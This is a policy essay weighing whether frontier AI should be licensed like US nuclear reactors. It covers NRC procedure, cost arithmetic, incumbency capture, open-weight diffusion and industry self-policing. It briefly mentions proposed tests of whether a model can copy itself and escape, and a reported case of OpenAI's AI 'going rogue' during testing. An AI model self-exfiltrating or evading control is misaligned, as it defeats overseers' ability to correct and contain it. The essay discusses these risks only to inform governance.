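# The case for licensing frontier AI like nuclear power: four structural similarities and the software objection

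## What nuclear licensing is and how the argument for AI runs

Under the proposal to license AI like nuclear power, a company would need government permission before it builds or releases frontier AI, much as an electricity company needs permission before it builds and runs a nuclear reactor. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the term also covers the companies that build them. In the United States, civilian reactors are licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a specialist federal agency that took over the job from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975.

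Supporters of the proposal point to *structural similarities* between the two industries, meaning likenesses in how they work and where their risks fall. They do not think that a language model works like a reactor. They usually cite four similarities: a few developers bear very high costs, there is a small chance of catastrophe, much of the harm would fall on outsiders, and the regulator has to rely on the developer's own *safety analysis*, the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough. Opponents usually reply that AI is general-purpose software, and that nobody licenses software the way they license power stations.

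### What counts as a licence

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity. It carries conditions, and the authority that granted it can revoke it. In debates about AI, people often use the word for weaker arrangements, so it helps to apply each of them to the same example, a company that wants to train a model larger than any it has trained before.

Under a registration rule, a company puts its name and a few facts about the project on a government list and can then start work. A reporting duty requires more information, such as test results or prompt notice of an accident, and may continue for years, but the company still does not have to wait for an answer. In both cases, the company can carry on unless officials find some other legal ground to stop it. Under a licensing rule, the company cannot start until the regulator approves. An arrangement that only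 lets officials look at a model before release, like the voluntary one the White House called for in June 2026, is therefore not on its face a licence.

Product certification is closer to licensing, and the two are easy to confuse because nuclear law contains both. A certificate applies to a design, so the NRC can certify a standard reactor design once and its engineers need not review the same cooling system again for every order. An operator still needs a licence to build that reactor at a particular site, and the licence review also covers the site, the operator's staff and its finances. In AI, regulators would use certification to judge whether a given model is acceptable, while under licensing they could also judge whether a particular company is fit to have it.

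Under a liability system, a company can train its model without permission, and if somebody gets hurt, a court decides who pays. The threat of paying may make the company careful beforehand, provided it has the money. A country can use both liability and licensing, and most do for reactors.

Many ordinary activities, such as driving, need a licence in this sense. A *nuclear-style* licence differs in who bears the burden of proof and in what happens after it is granted. A learner driver passes a test that the examiner wrote, whereas an applicant for a reactor licence has to write its own safety argument and persuade a specialist regulator of it. Inspections then continue after the licence is granted.

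### How a reactor gets its licence

The older route to an NRC licence requires a construction permit and then an operating licence. A newer route merges the two into a single combined licence, but the steps are much the same.

The company first submits an application, and the main part of it is the safety analysis report. The report describes the site and the plant, then analyses what could go wrong. Much of it covers *design-basis accidents*, which a plant must be able to withstand without harm to people or the environment. For example, the analysts assume that a large cooling pipe breaks, then calculate how hot the fuel gets while emergency pumps push water back in. They must show that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius). They must also show *defence in depth*, which means that the plant has several barriers, so that a single failure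 does not let radiation out. Since the 1970s, engineers have also used probabilistic risk assessment, which traces chains of failures and estimates how likely each chain is.

All this produces a great deal of paperwork. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety specialists writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that the licensing process exists to make people reason about the plant, weigh one architecture against another, and explain why the result is safe. They are responding to companies that want language models to draft the documents. Their point matters just as much for anyone who wants to copy the process, since copying its form without the reasoning would be close to worthless.

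*Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a new rule that lets license applicants reuse analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors. The NRC still judges the commercial project for itself.

The NRC's staff then check that the application is complete enough to accept. If it is, they review it against published criteria, send the company rounds of questions, and sometimes run their own calculations as a check. The company pays for their time by the hour. The staff finish with a written safety evaluation, and a separate review covers effects on the environment.

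The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts established by statute, provides a second review. It advises the commissioners independently of the staff and can tell them when staff reviewers have missed something. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule, announced in November, that would focus the committee on first-of-a-kind designs and emerging safety issues. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. If the aim is to reserve scarce expertise for what is new, this approach would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because nearly every application would be for something new.

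The next step is a hearing, where people with a stake in the outcome, such as neighbours or a state government, can contest particular points before a panel of judges. For a construction permit, the law requires a hearing even when nobody objects, so that someone outside the staff checks whether the review was good enough. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a final rule from April, loosens the requirements for how the agency conducts these mandatory hearings.

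If the application passes review, the NRC issues the licence. The standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety", which is not a guarantee against accidents. The licence comes with technical specifications that limit variables such as temperature and pressure and list the equipment that has to work. If a required pump is out of service for longer than the specifications permit, the operator must shut the reactor down without waiting for the NRC to intervene.

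Operators change their plants, so the rules must specify which changes need new approval. Roughly, an operator can make a change without approval if it increases accident risk no more than minimally, and must otherwise apply for a licence amendment. An AI licence would need a similar rule almost immediately, because developers alter their models far more often than utilities alter their reactors.

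Inspection continues for as long as the plant runs. The NRC keeps resident inspectors with offices at each plant and also sends specialist teams. It can also suspend a plant's operations. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had occurred and no court had found anyone liable. The plant stayed shut for about two years. A registration rule or a liability suit probably could not have done the same. This power to act before an accident is a large part of what people want when they ask for nuclear-style licensing of AI.

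On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed what it described as its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades, covering everything from siting to decommissioning. Operating licences would renew for 40 years at a time instead of 20, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Guerra and Khlaaf had already criticised efforts to speed up reactor licensing to power AI data centres, arguing that the rush weakens safety standards and the regulator's independence. Under the NRC's proposal, applicants would still have to show safety before receiving a licence, but the way they show it and the licence's length would change.

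### How the proposal reached AI

The best-known early call for an AI licence came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license work above some threshold of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also proposed audits by outside experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape. He wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects.

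Altman's endorsement of licensing was open to suspicion because a licence would bind OpenAI but also hinder anyone trying to catch up with it. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying at the same hearing, preferred rules on particular uses of AI, which also suited her company. This doesn't settle whether licensing is a good idea, but it makes Altman's endorsement weak evidence, so the argument needs other support.

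The nuclear precedent Altman cited at that hearing was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. His nuclear comparison was therefore about overseeing governments, while the licence in his testimony was for American companies.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) gave the licensing idea most of its detail. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and several AI companies. The paper defines frontier AI as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It gives three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. It is hard to make a released model reliably refuse harmful uses. Capabilities also spread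 through theft, open release or imitation.

Each of these is a reason to act before the model is released. Anderljung and colleagues began with safety standards, then added registration and reporting to keep the government informed, and turned last to enforcement, where a licence was one option alongside giving a supervisor the power to penalise breaches. They thought that a licence made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that requiring one for the models of 2023 might be excessive. The paper is often described as less hesitant about licensing than this. Its position also suggests a good test of later proposals, which is whether the risk has grown enough and whether milder tools have failed.

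By October 2026 at least one insider thought the milder approach was no longer adequate. David Robinson left OpenAI and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its preparedness framework (its policy for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. His essay criticized what OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. Robinson argued that the failures that come with trial and error grow more serious as models grow more capable, and cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

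Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants how to use layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot end in disaster. Robinson wrote that AI companies do not know how to do this, "but other people do".

Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, took the essay as a call for regulation. The passages that Reuters and Constantin quote only describe how a plant runs, and a company could adopt all of those practices without a regulator. Getting from Robinson's complaint to a licence requires the further premise that companies in a race won't adopt them unless somebody makes them. That is plausible, and Robinson's description of a company sprinting from launch to launch is some evidence for it,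 but it is one former employee's account. OpenAI answered that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. Even if that is entirely true, OpenAI still decides when it needs to, and a licence would move that decision to somebody else.

### Power plants are not bombs

People who compare AI to nuclear technology mean several different things, and most of those who have written about it did not mean reactors. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI and sorted them by the problem they address. Some study the years around the invention of the bomb, when scientists and governments first tried to control it. Others borrow strategic ideas such as deterrence, or take treaties and the IAEA as a model for international bodies. Only a final group, of about seven works, looks at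 safety regulation inside a country, with the NRC and the US aviation regulator as possible models. Hatz describes this group as relatively new.

The difference matters because objections to one comparison often don't apply to the other. Hatz collects several criticisms of an "IAEA for AI". One is that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, but it deals with sovereign states, whereas the NRC deals with companies that it can order to shut down. Another is that private firms play a leading role in AI, which fits poorly with a treaty between governments but suits reactor licensing, where private firms hold many of the licences. Critics also say that AI lacks the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima. That hurts a treaty more than a domestic statute, which needs a majority in one legislature.

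Defenders of the power-plant comparison can set aside much of the literature against the nuclear analogy, but two of its criticisms still apply. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, no matter who monitors it. AI also develops faster than institutions respond, which is at least as much of a problem for a licensing office as for a treaty body.

The works on domestic regulation agree on a fair amount. One proposal in Hatz's review, "affirmative safety", would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds, which is nearly the same as what a reactor applicant must do. Several authors want a single outside body with a clear mandate. They also say AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power because the models are opaque, technology companies control them, the safety goals may be ambiguous, and the information is sensitive. They tend to recommend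 adapting the nuclear arrangements instead of copying them, for example by using private auditors under public oversight.

Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. Some of that optimism probably comes from how the review chose its material. It included only works that engaged with the nuclear domain and made recommendations for AI, so an author who looked at reactors and concluded only that there was nothing to learn would not appear. The review therefore shows what people have built on the comparison, but provides little evidence of how many experts reject it.

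Hatz also defends the nuclear analogy against the objection that the two technologies are too different. Hatz argues that most uses of the analogy do not need close similarity, such as supplying vocabulary, warning of what has failed before, and making ambitious proposals thinkable. That seems right, but it does not help the case for licensing, which rests on the claim that reactors need a licence and AI is like a reactor in the ways that count. This use of the analogy transfers a policy directly from one technology to the other, which Hatz grants does require similarity.

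### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Nuclear reactors have four features: few developers with very high costs, a small chance of catastrophe, harm that falls on outsiders, and a regulator that relies on the developer's own safety analysis.
2. Those features justify requiring a licence for reactors.
3. Frontier AI has the same features.
4. No difference between reactors and frontier AI defeats the inference.

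Therefore, frontier AI should require a licence.

Almost nobody disputes the first premise. The second is less secure than it looks, because the reasons that would justify reactor licensing differ from the reasons it exists. After the war, the US government held a monopoly on atomic energy. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to enter the industry if they obtained a licence. Reactor licensing therefore loosened a state monopoly, while AI licensing would restrict an industry that has grown up without it. Lawmakers in 1954 were also thinking about bombs, since the material that fuels a reactor is related to the material used in nuclear weapons.

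The premise is better read as a claim about what justifies the licence today than as a claim about history. If a reactor's fuel were useless for weapons but the reactor could still melt down and contaminate a region, most people would still want it to be licensed, for reasons much like the ones in the list.

Another doubt is that reactor licensing may have gone too far. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the 2026 proposal strips out "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Nieh's complaint is about how much the agency demands, so someone who agrees with him can still think reactors need a licence. But his complaint weakens any argument that AI should be licensed the same way because the approach worked for reactors.

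The third premise is factual, and the answer may well differ from one feature to the next. It is also a matter of degree, since frontier AI could have few developers now and many in five years. Most of the public argument is about the fourth premise. A difference between nuclear power and AI matters here only if it affects the reasons for licensing. The fact that a reactor is made of steel and a model is made of numbers doesn't matter in itself, but its consequences may. A reactor stays where its owner built it, while a copied model can run anywhere, so revoking a licence might stop the reactor but not the model. The objection that AI is general-purpose software, which Khlaaf among others presses, is the main attempt to find a relevant difference.

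The argument for licensing AI could be made without reactors. If a small chance of catastrophe and harm to outsiders are good reasons to require a licence, they are good reasons wherever they occur, and one could apply them to AI directly. The nuclear example shows that a society has accepted this principle in at least one case, and that a licensing system of this kind can function.

### Features that make a licence needed, and features that make it workable

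The premises list four features side by side, as if they all did the same job. They do not, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let $H$ be the harm from a catastrophe and $\Delta p$ the amount by which licensing lowers its yearly probability across the whole industry. Let $C$ be the yearly cost of licensing, counting delay and lost benefits as well as inspectors' wages. Leaving aside any smaller harms that it prevents, a licence is worth having when

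$$\Delta p \times H > C$$

and when no milder rule would achieve the same reduction for less.

In a made-up example, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and licensing lowers its yearly probability by 0.01 percentage points, a benefit worth $100 million a year. If licensing costs each of five developers $10 million a year, the total is $50 million, so it passes a cost-benefit test.

Tail risk and harm to outsiders together make a licence necessary. *Tail risk* is a small chance of an outcome so severe that it makes up much of the expected harm. This is why $H$ is so large, and without it the left side shrinks to almost nothing. Harm to outsiders, which economists call an *externality*, explains why the state has to step in. If the developers themselves stood to lose the whole trillion dollars, they would spend up to $100 million a year on the same reduction in risk without being ordered to.

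Having few developers makes licensing workable by keeping $C$ down, but it isn't a reason to require a licence. If the same danger were spread over 500 developers, licensing them at $10 million each would cost $5 billion, fifty times the benefit. The danger would remain, but licensing would be a bad way to deal with it. A regulator would then look for something else to control, such as the supply of advanced chips, which several of the works in Hatz's review propose.

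Reliance on the developer's own analysis affects how a licence has to work, but it is not itself a reason to require one. Because the regulator knows less than the companies, the applicant must carry the burden of proof, and the regulator needs people who can find flaws in the applicant's argument. This reliance also affects $\Delta p$. If officials approve a safety analysis they cannot check, the probability of disaster barely changes and the country bears $C$ for very little benefit.

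An industry with three of the four features may or may not justify licensing, depending on which one is missing. For example, two companies make the operating systems for nearly all the world's smartphones. The work is very expensive, and both firms know far more about their code than any official does. But hardly anyone wants to license them like reactors, because few people expect a phone's operating system to cause a catastrophe.

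## Few developers with very high costs

The NRC can examine every American reactor closely because reactors are few and expensive. These conditions make licensing workable, but they aren't the reason it is needed. Frontier AI also has few developers and high costs, though the two industries are less alike in this respect than this suggests.

### The two industries in numbers

In early 2025, 21 parent companies operated all 94 commercial reactors in the United States, at 54 sites, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC by the Numbers*. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear explained* still counts 94 as of March 2026. Other counts give 95 because they include the Palisades plant in Michigan, which regained its operational status in 2025 but had not yet restarted, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

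NRC staff spent about 5,960 hours on inspection and assessment at each operating reactor in fiscal year 2024. An NRC employee does roughly 1,500 hours of direct work a year, so each reactor had the equivalent of about four full-time staff. That is enough time to learn details such as which pump keeps failing and which repairs the managers tend to postpone.

The NRC also licenses people who use radioactive material in hospitals, universities and factories. It oversees more than 2,000 of these licences directly and carries out 600 to 800 inspections a year, so a typical licensee sees an inspector about once every three years. State governments handle another 15,000 licences. Governments can license large industries, but a small industry lets the regulator examine each licensee in depth, which is what people mean when they ask for AI to be licensed like a reactor.

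New reactors are rarer still. Between June 2007 and early 2025 the NRC accepted 18 applications for combined licences, about one a year, and applicants asked it to suspend or cancel ten of those reviews. The only reactors completed under a combined licence are Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They cost their owners about $31 billion, according to an Associated Press calculation in WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*. The original contractor, Westinghouse, also paid the owners $3.7 billion to leave the project, which brings the total to nearly $35 billion. S&P Global (2024) cautions that the true total is hard to determine, partly because each owner had its own financing costs.

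The number of AI developers depends on how close to the frontier a company must be to count. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, together with the chipmaker Nvidia. These five developers are a fair working list of American companies at or near the frontier. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe AI development as spread over tens of firms and countries, and count 51 notable models released by companies in 2023 alone. The two accounts are compatible because most of those models were well short of the frontier. Chinese developers are a harder case for licensing, because they are close to the frontier but outside the reach of an American licence.

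Developers rarely publish what a training run costs. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and in 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the models then in training at around $1 billion. Beyond the final training run, a company also pays for failed experiments, researchers' salaries and the computers that serve its customers. Fundraising gives some idea of the scale of these costs. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in a single private funding round, which would nearly pay for both new reactors at Vogtle.

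### What a review would cost

The law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets a rate of $337 for each hour of staff time, or $154 if the applicant is developing an advanced reactor. The commission also charges an annual fee of about $5.55 million for each operating reactor.

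Suppose that a full safety review costs $50 million. This is an illustrative figure, but at $337 an hour it would buy about 148,000 hours, or a team of 100 people for a year. The same review weighs very differently on different projects:

| Project | Cost of project | $50 million review as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Two reactors at Vogtle | $35 billion | 0.14% |
| Large AI training run | $1 billion | 5% |
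| Small AI training run | $5 million | 1,000% |

Nobody would cancel a $35 billion plant over 0.14% of its cost. A developer would notice 5% but probably wouldn't change its plans. The small developer would have to pay ten times what its model costs, so the licence would in practice stop it from training the model.

Waiting for a licence is also likely to cost an AI developer more than the fee. A 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC cites periods of 12 and 18 months for final decisions on applications. A developer that expects a new model to earn $500 million a month would lose $6 billion in sales during a 12-month wait, 120 times the fee, and its rivals abroad might have a better model by then. A reactor that starts a year late also loses money, but it still has decades of operation ahead.

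A few developers could also file many applications. If five companies each kept up the pace of David Robinson's time at OpenAI (12 launches in three and a half years), the regulator would receive about 17 applications a year, nearly as many as the NRC accepted for combined licences in 17 years. At $50 million each, the reviews would cost $850 million a year and need about 1,700 staff. The NRC's budget for fiscal year 2026 is $971.5 million, and about 1,580 of its staff work directly on its mission.

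So a reactor-style review of every launch would require something like a second NRC. A regulator could reduce the work by reviewing a family of models once and then checking only what changed, much as the NRC certifies standard reactor designs. Developers could afford the reviews either way, but it would be much harder to find 1,700 people who can critically examine a developer's safety analysis and would choose to work for the government over the developer.

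Novelty would also make it hard to cap fees. Since October 2026 the NRC has capped what it charges for a review, and if a review exceeds the cap through no fault of the applicant, neither that applicant nor any other licensee pays the difference. Some commenters on the rule feared that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap, which the NRC denies. The NRC can set sensible caps because it has records of past reviews. An AI regulator would have no such records for years, so its early caps would be guesses.

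### The chip-factory test

Having few developers and high costs is not in itself a reason to require a licence. Factories that make the most advanced computer chips don't need one, even though three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make nearly all of these chips and a new factory costs roughly $20 billion. There are more frontier AI developers than that, and the cost of a factory is comparable to that of a reactor.

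Yet no specialist regulator has to approve a safety analysis of a whole chip factory before anyone builds it. In the United States, a chip factory needs some permits, such as those for air pollution, and must follow rules for handling dangerous chemicals, including some very poisonous gases. But a paint factory or a refinery with similar emissions and chemicals would face the same kind of rules, regardless of how many companies were in the industry.

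A leak at a chip factory could kill workers and perhaps neighbours, but it would not make a region uninhabitable. If a bad production run ruins a month's chips, the owner and its customers bear most of the loss. A long stoppage at TSMC would hurt the world economy, and governments worry about that, but they respond by paying for factories elsewhere. A safety licence would offer little protection against an earthquake or a blockade. Having few firms and high costs is therefore not enough to justify licensing an industry.

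The chip industry also shows that an industry is easier to regulate when it has few companies. When the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips for military reasons, it could do so largely by regulating a handful of companies.

### Will it stay a small industry?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the group of capable developers will stay small. Better hardware and algorithms keep reducing the cost of training a model to any given level of capability. Once the cost is low enough, too many people will be able to build such a model for anyone to police. They think licensing would delay this by a few years at most.

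They give two pieces of evidence. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, needed only 384 graphics chips for 60 days. They put Falcon's cost at under $1 million. The hourly prices they quote give a range of $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their figure assumes a price near the low end, but their point still holds at $2.3 million.

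How long a licence would buy depends on how fast costs fall. If a capability costs $C_0$ to train today and the cost halves every $h$ years, the time until it costs only $C$ is

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{C_0}{C}$$

A 44-fold fall in seven years means the cost halved about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $5 million in a little under ten years. If the cost halved every eight months, it would take about five years. Five years is arguably "a few", but a government would have time to do quite a lot in ten.

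The cost of matching an earlier language model seems to be falling quickly. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. On many tests V3 did at least as well as the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released less than two years earlier. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it somewhat understates what the company spent to reach that level.

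Capabilities also spread through *open-weight* models. DeepSeek published V3 this way, so anyone can download the trained model and run or modify it without paying for the training. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models one generation behind the frontier were free to download, and that users could cheaply remove the models' safeguards with further training. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still only months behind the best closed ones.

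Demand for open-weight models is also strong. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter calling for wider adoption of these models. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Any licence that restricted the release of weights would have to overcome the signatories' opposition.

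This evidence partly supports the objection, because a capability that only a few companies have today can be on thousands of computers within a year, which is faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But it spreads this way because a few well-funded companies train these models and then give them away. Very few organisations can train anything near the frontier from scratch. A regulator could still license those in its jurisdiction, provided the licence covered releasing weights as well as training. It could do nothing about a model that a company publishes in another country.

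### Does the danger move with the frontier?

Supporters of licensing answer the problem of falling costs with a threshold that moves. Suppose the rule covers any training run that costs more than a tenth of the most expensive run to date. If the record is $1 billion, the threshold is $100 million, and if the record rises to $5 billion two years later, the threshold rises to $500 million. The group of licensees stays small no matter how cheap older models become.

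A $200 million training run would need a licence in the first year but not in the third, even though the same money would by then buy a far more capable model. It is odd to exempt the better model if the first was dangerous enough to need a licence, though whether this matters depends on the kind of danger.

A model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus doesn't become safer when more capable models appear. The danger begins at a fixed level of capability, so a licensing threshold that keeps rising will eventually stop covering that model. A government would then need other controls, for instance on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

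Finding flaws in software is different because the danger is greatest at the frontier and declines as everyone else catches up. A model better at this than any earlier model will find flaws that nobody has fixed, and an attacker could use them at once. Two years later, defenders will have run models at least as good over the same programs and fixed much of what they found. A moving threshold therefore tracks this danger quite well. It also suits capabilities that surprise their own developers, since surprises are most likely in a model unlike any before it. Anderljung and colleagues gave such surprises as one reason for regulating frontier models in particular.

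Delaying the spread of a capability by two years prevents real harm if hospitals and water companies use the time to fix their software. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a delay of a few years as a small benefit from an intrusive system, which it would be if nobody used the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that licensing only the most powerful models may be more feasible. They still think that enforcement would take extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied willingly. That seems overstated for the frontier itself, at least within one country, because data centres that cost billions are hard to hide. The objection is more convincing for models just below the licensing threshold. Klyman and Piliero point to Nvidia's repeated circumvention of American export controls, which the company achieved partly by designing chips that fell just short of the limits. AI developers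 could similarly keep their models just under a training threshold.

### Would a licence protect the incumbents?

An industry with five leading companies is easy to license, but those companies would also like to keep new competitors out. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, raises this objection in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC issues and oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Wheeler's experience, the licensees gained near-monopolies, turned their economic power into political power, and gradually weakened the public duties that came with their licences. He expects the same in AI. He would keep the safety standards and the new agency from Altman's proposal, and apply the standards to everyone who offers AI.

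In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, made the more pointed accusation that Anthropic was frightening people about AI in pursuit of *regulatory capture*, which means bending regulation to serve the companies under it. Critics on the left make much the same charge. Toscano (2026) argues in *The Superintelligence Racket* that an industry that needs enormous investment and has yet to show it can reliably make a profit will naturally look to the state as its guarantor. His essay appeared on the day Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

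Wheeler's experience is weaker evidence about AI than it first seems, because most of the monopoly power he describes came from the scarcity of the airwaves. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering with each other, so giving one company a broadcast licence means refusing it to another. Nothing like that limits the number of AI models, and a regulator could license every applicant that meets the standard, as the NRC may with reactors. Wheeler notes that AI is not scarce in the way the airwaves are, although he uses the point to argue that unlicensed models would be everywhere.

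Licensing adds to the cost of entry, but a newcomer that can raise $1 billion for a training run can find another $50 million for a licence, and an exemption for small companies would spare everyone else. Regulators can also charge newcomers lower fees. The NRC's $154 rate for advanced reactors is less than half its normal rate, and dozens of organisations, many of them Silicon Valley startups, are trying to bring new reactor designs to market. Still, it would be hard to call the nuclear industry open. Vogtle's two reactors were the first anyone had built in the United States in decades, though licensing was surely not the only reason for the gap.

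None of this deals with capture after licences are granted, when incumbents can press for weaker standards. Reactor vents are a worrying example. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, European regulators began requiring filters that remove radioactivity from gas vented in an emergency. Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* recounts that the American industry considered the filters too expensive, and neither American nor Japanese regulators required them. In 2011 three reactors at Fukushima in Japan released unfiltered gas, and the contamination forced about 100,000 people from their homes for years.

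The NRC's staff then recommended filters for some American reactors, at an estimated $15 million to $20 million each, or about three times the annual fee a reactor pays today. The commissioners did not order them. That decision is consistent with regulatory capture, but the commissioners may simply have judged that the benefit was too small. An AI regulator funded by fees from five companies would face more pressure than the NRC, which deals with 21 parent companies. Funding it from general taxation would remove at least that source of dependence.

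Narayanan and Kapoor identify another risk, which would exist even with an honest regulator. If thousands of applications run on the same few models, a flaw in one model can affect every application built on it. High training costs already push the industry toward a small number of models, and licensing could only push it further.

### Could so few companies police one another?

A small industry may not need a government licence if its members have good reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, and they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, his study of INPO, the sociologist Joseph Rees judged the resulting self-regulation a surprising success.

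INPO collects operating data from its members, inspects their plants, and shares what works. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh says INPO's assessments are far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. Besides fear of an accident, members have financial reasons to accept this. Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Safer plants also shut down less often, and an INPO executive estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

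In his October 2026 article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj applies the idea to AI. He thinks that the largest companies increasingly see themselves as hostages of one another, and that they can use the nuclear industry as a blueprint for regulating themselves before they lose credibility. He calls government regulation essential and does not offer self-regulation as a replacement for it.

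Developers could have a very large incentive to inspect their rivals. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that a single AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation across the industry. If an accident at a rival cut Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation by 10%, Anthropic's shareholders would lose $200 billion, so it would be worth spending a great deal on inspecting the rival to prevent that.

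But the developers Bhardwaj calls hostages have conflicting incentives. They have a reason to restrain a reckless rival, because they would suffer if it had an accident, but they also feel compelled to keep up with it, which gives them a reason to cut corners. Nuclear utilities felt much less pressure to keep up with each other. In 1979 most of them were regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Illinois how to run its reactors better. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and either might gain some when the other runs into trouble.

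Rivals that agree on how fast to develop their products may also be breaking antitrust law. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, suspects that AI companies want the government to accept their warnings so that it will excuse them from competing. Whatever their motives, an AI version of INPO would need careful limits. Sharing the details of an accident is fairly easy to defend, but a private agreement to delay the next model is much harder to justify.

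The White House accord of September 2026 was a step towards self-policing. It followed a run of safety failures and calls for several layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, who also signed, called it only a start. Amodei's description fits better, because the accord is one page long, whereas INPO's strength comes from decades of visits by inspectors whose judgement its members have learned to take seriously.

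INPO also never worked alone. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the accident brought more regulation and stricter enforcement, so nobody can credit INPO with all the improvement. Eight years after the industry founded INPO, it was the NRC that ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty. Both organisations missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid.

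Some newcomers to nuclear power have yet to join the industry's voluntary system. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. These companies can put off joining INPO indefinitely, but they need a licence to sell power from a commercial reactor.

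## A small chance of catastrophe

Having few developers makes licensing affordable, but the main reason for it is tail risk, the small chance of an extremely severe outcome. An industry can have a large tail risk even if it has never had an accident, so a government that waits for accidents before acting may act too late.

### Two activities with the same average

Suppose activity A, such as using a dangerous type of machine, kills 1,000 people a year, one at a time. Activity B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and otherwise harms nobody. On average, each kills 1,000 people a year.

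The trial and error that David Robinson objected to at OpenAI works well for a danger like A. A government can count the deaths, try a rule, and count again. If the rule saves 100 lives a year, the statistics will show it within a few years.

With B there is nothing to count. The chance of seeing no accident in 20 years is

$$0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$$

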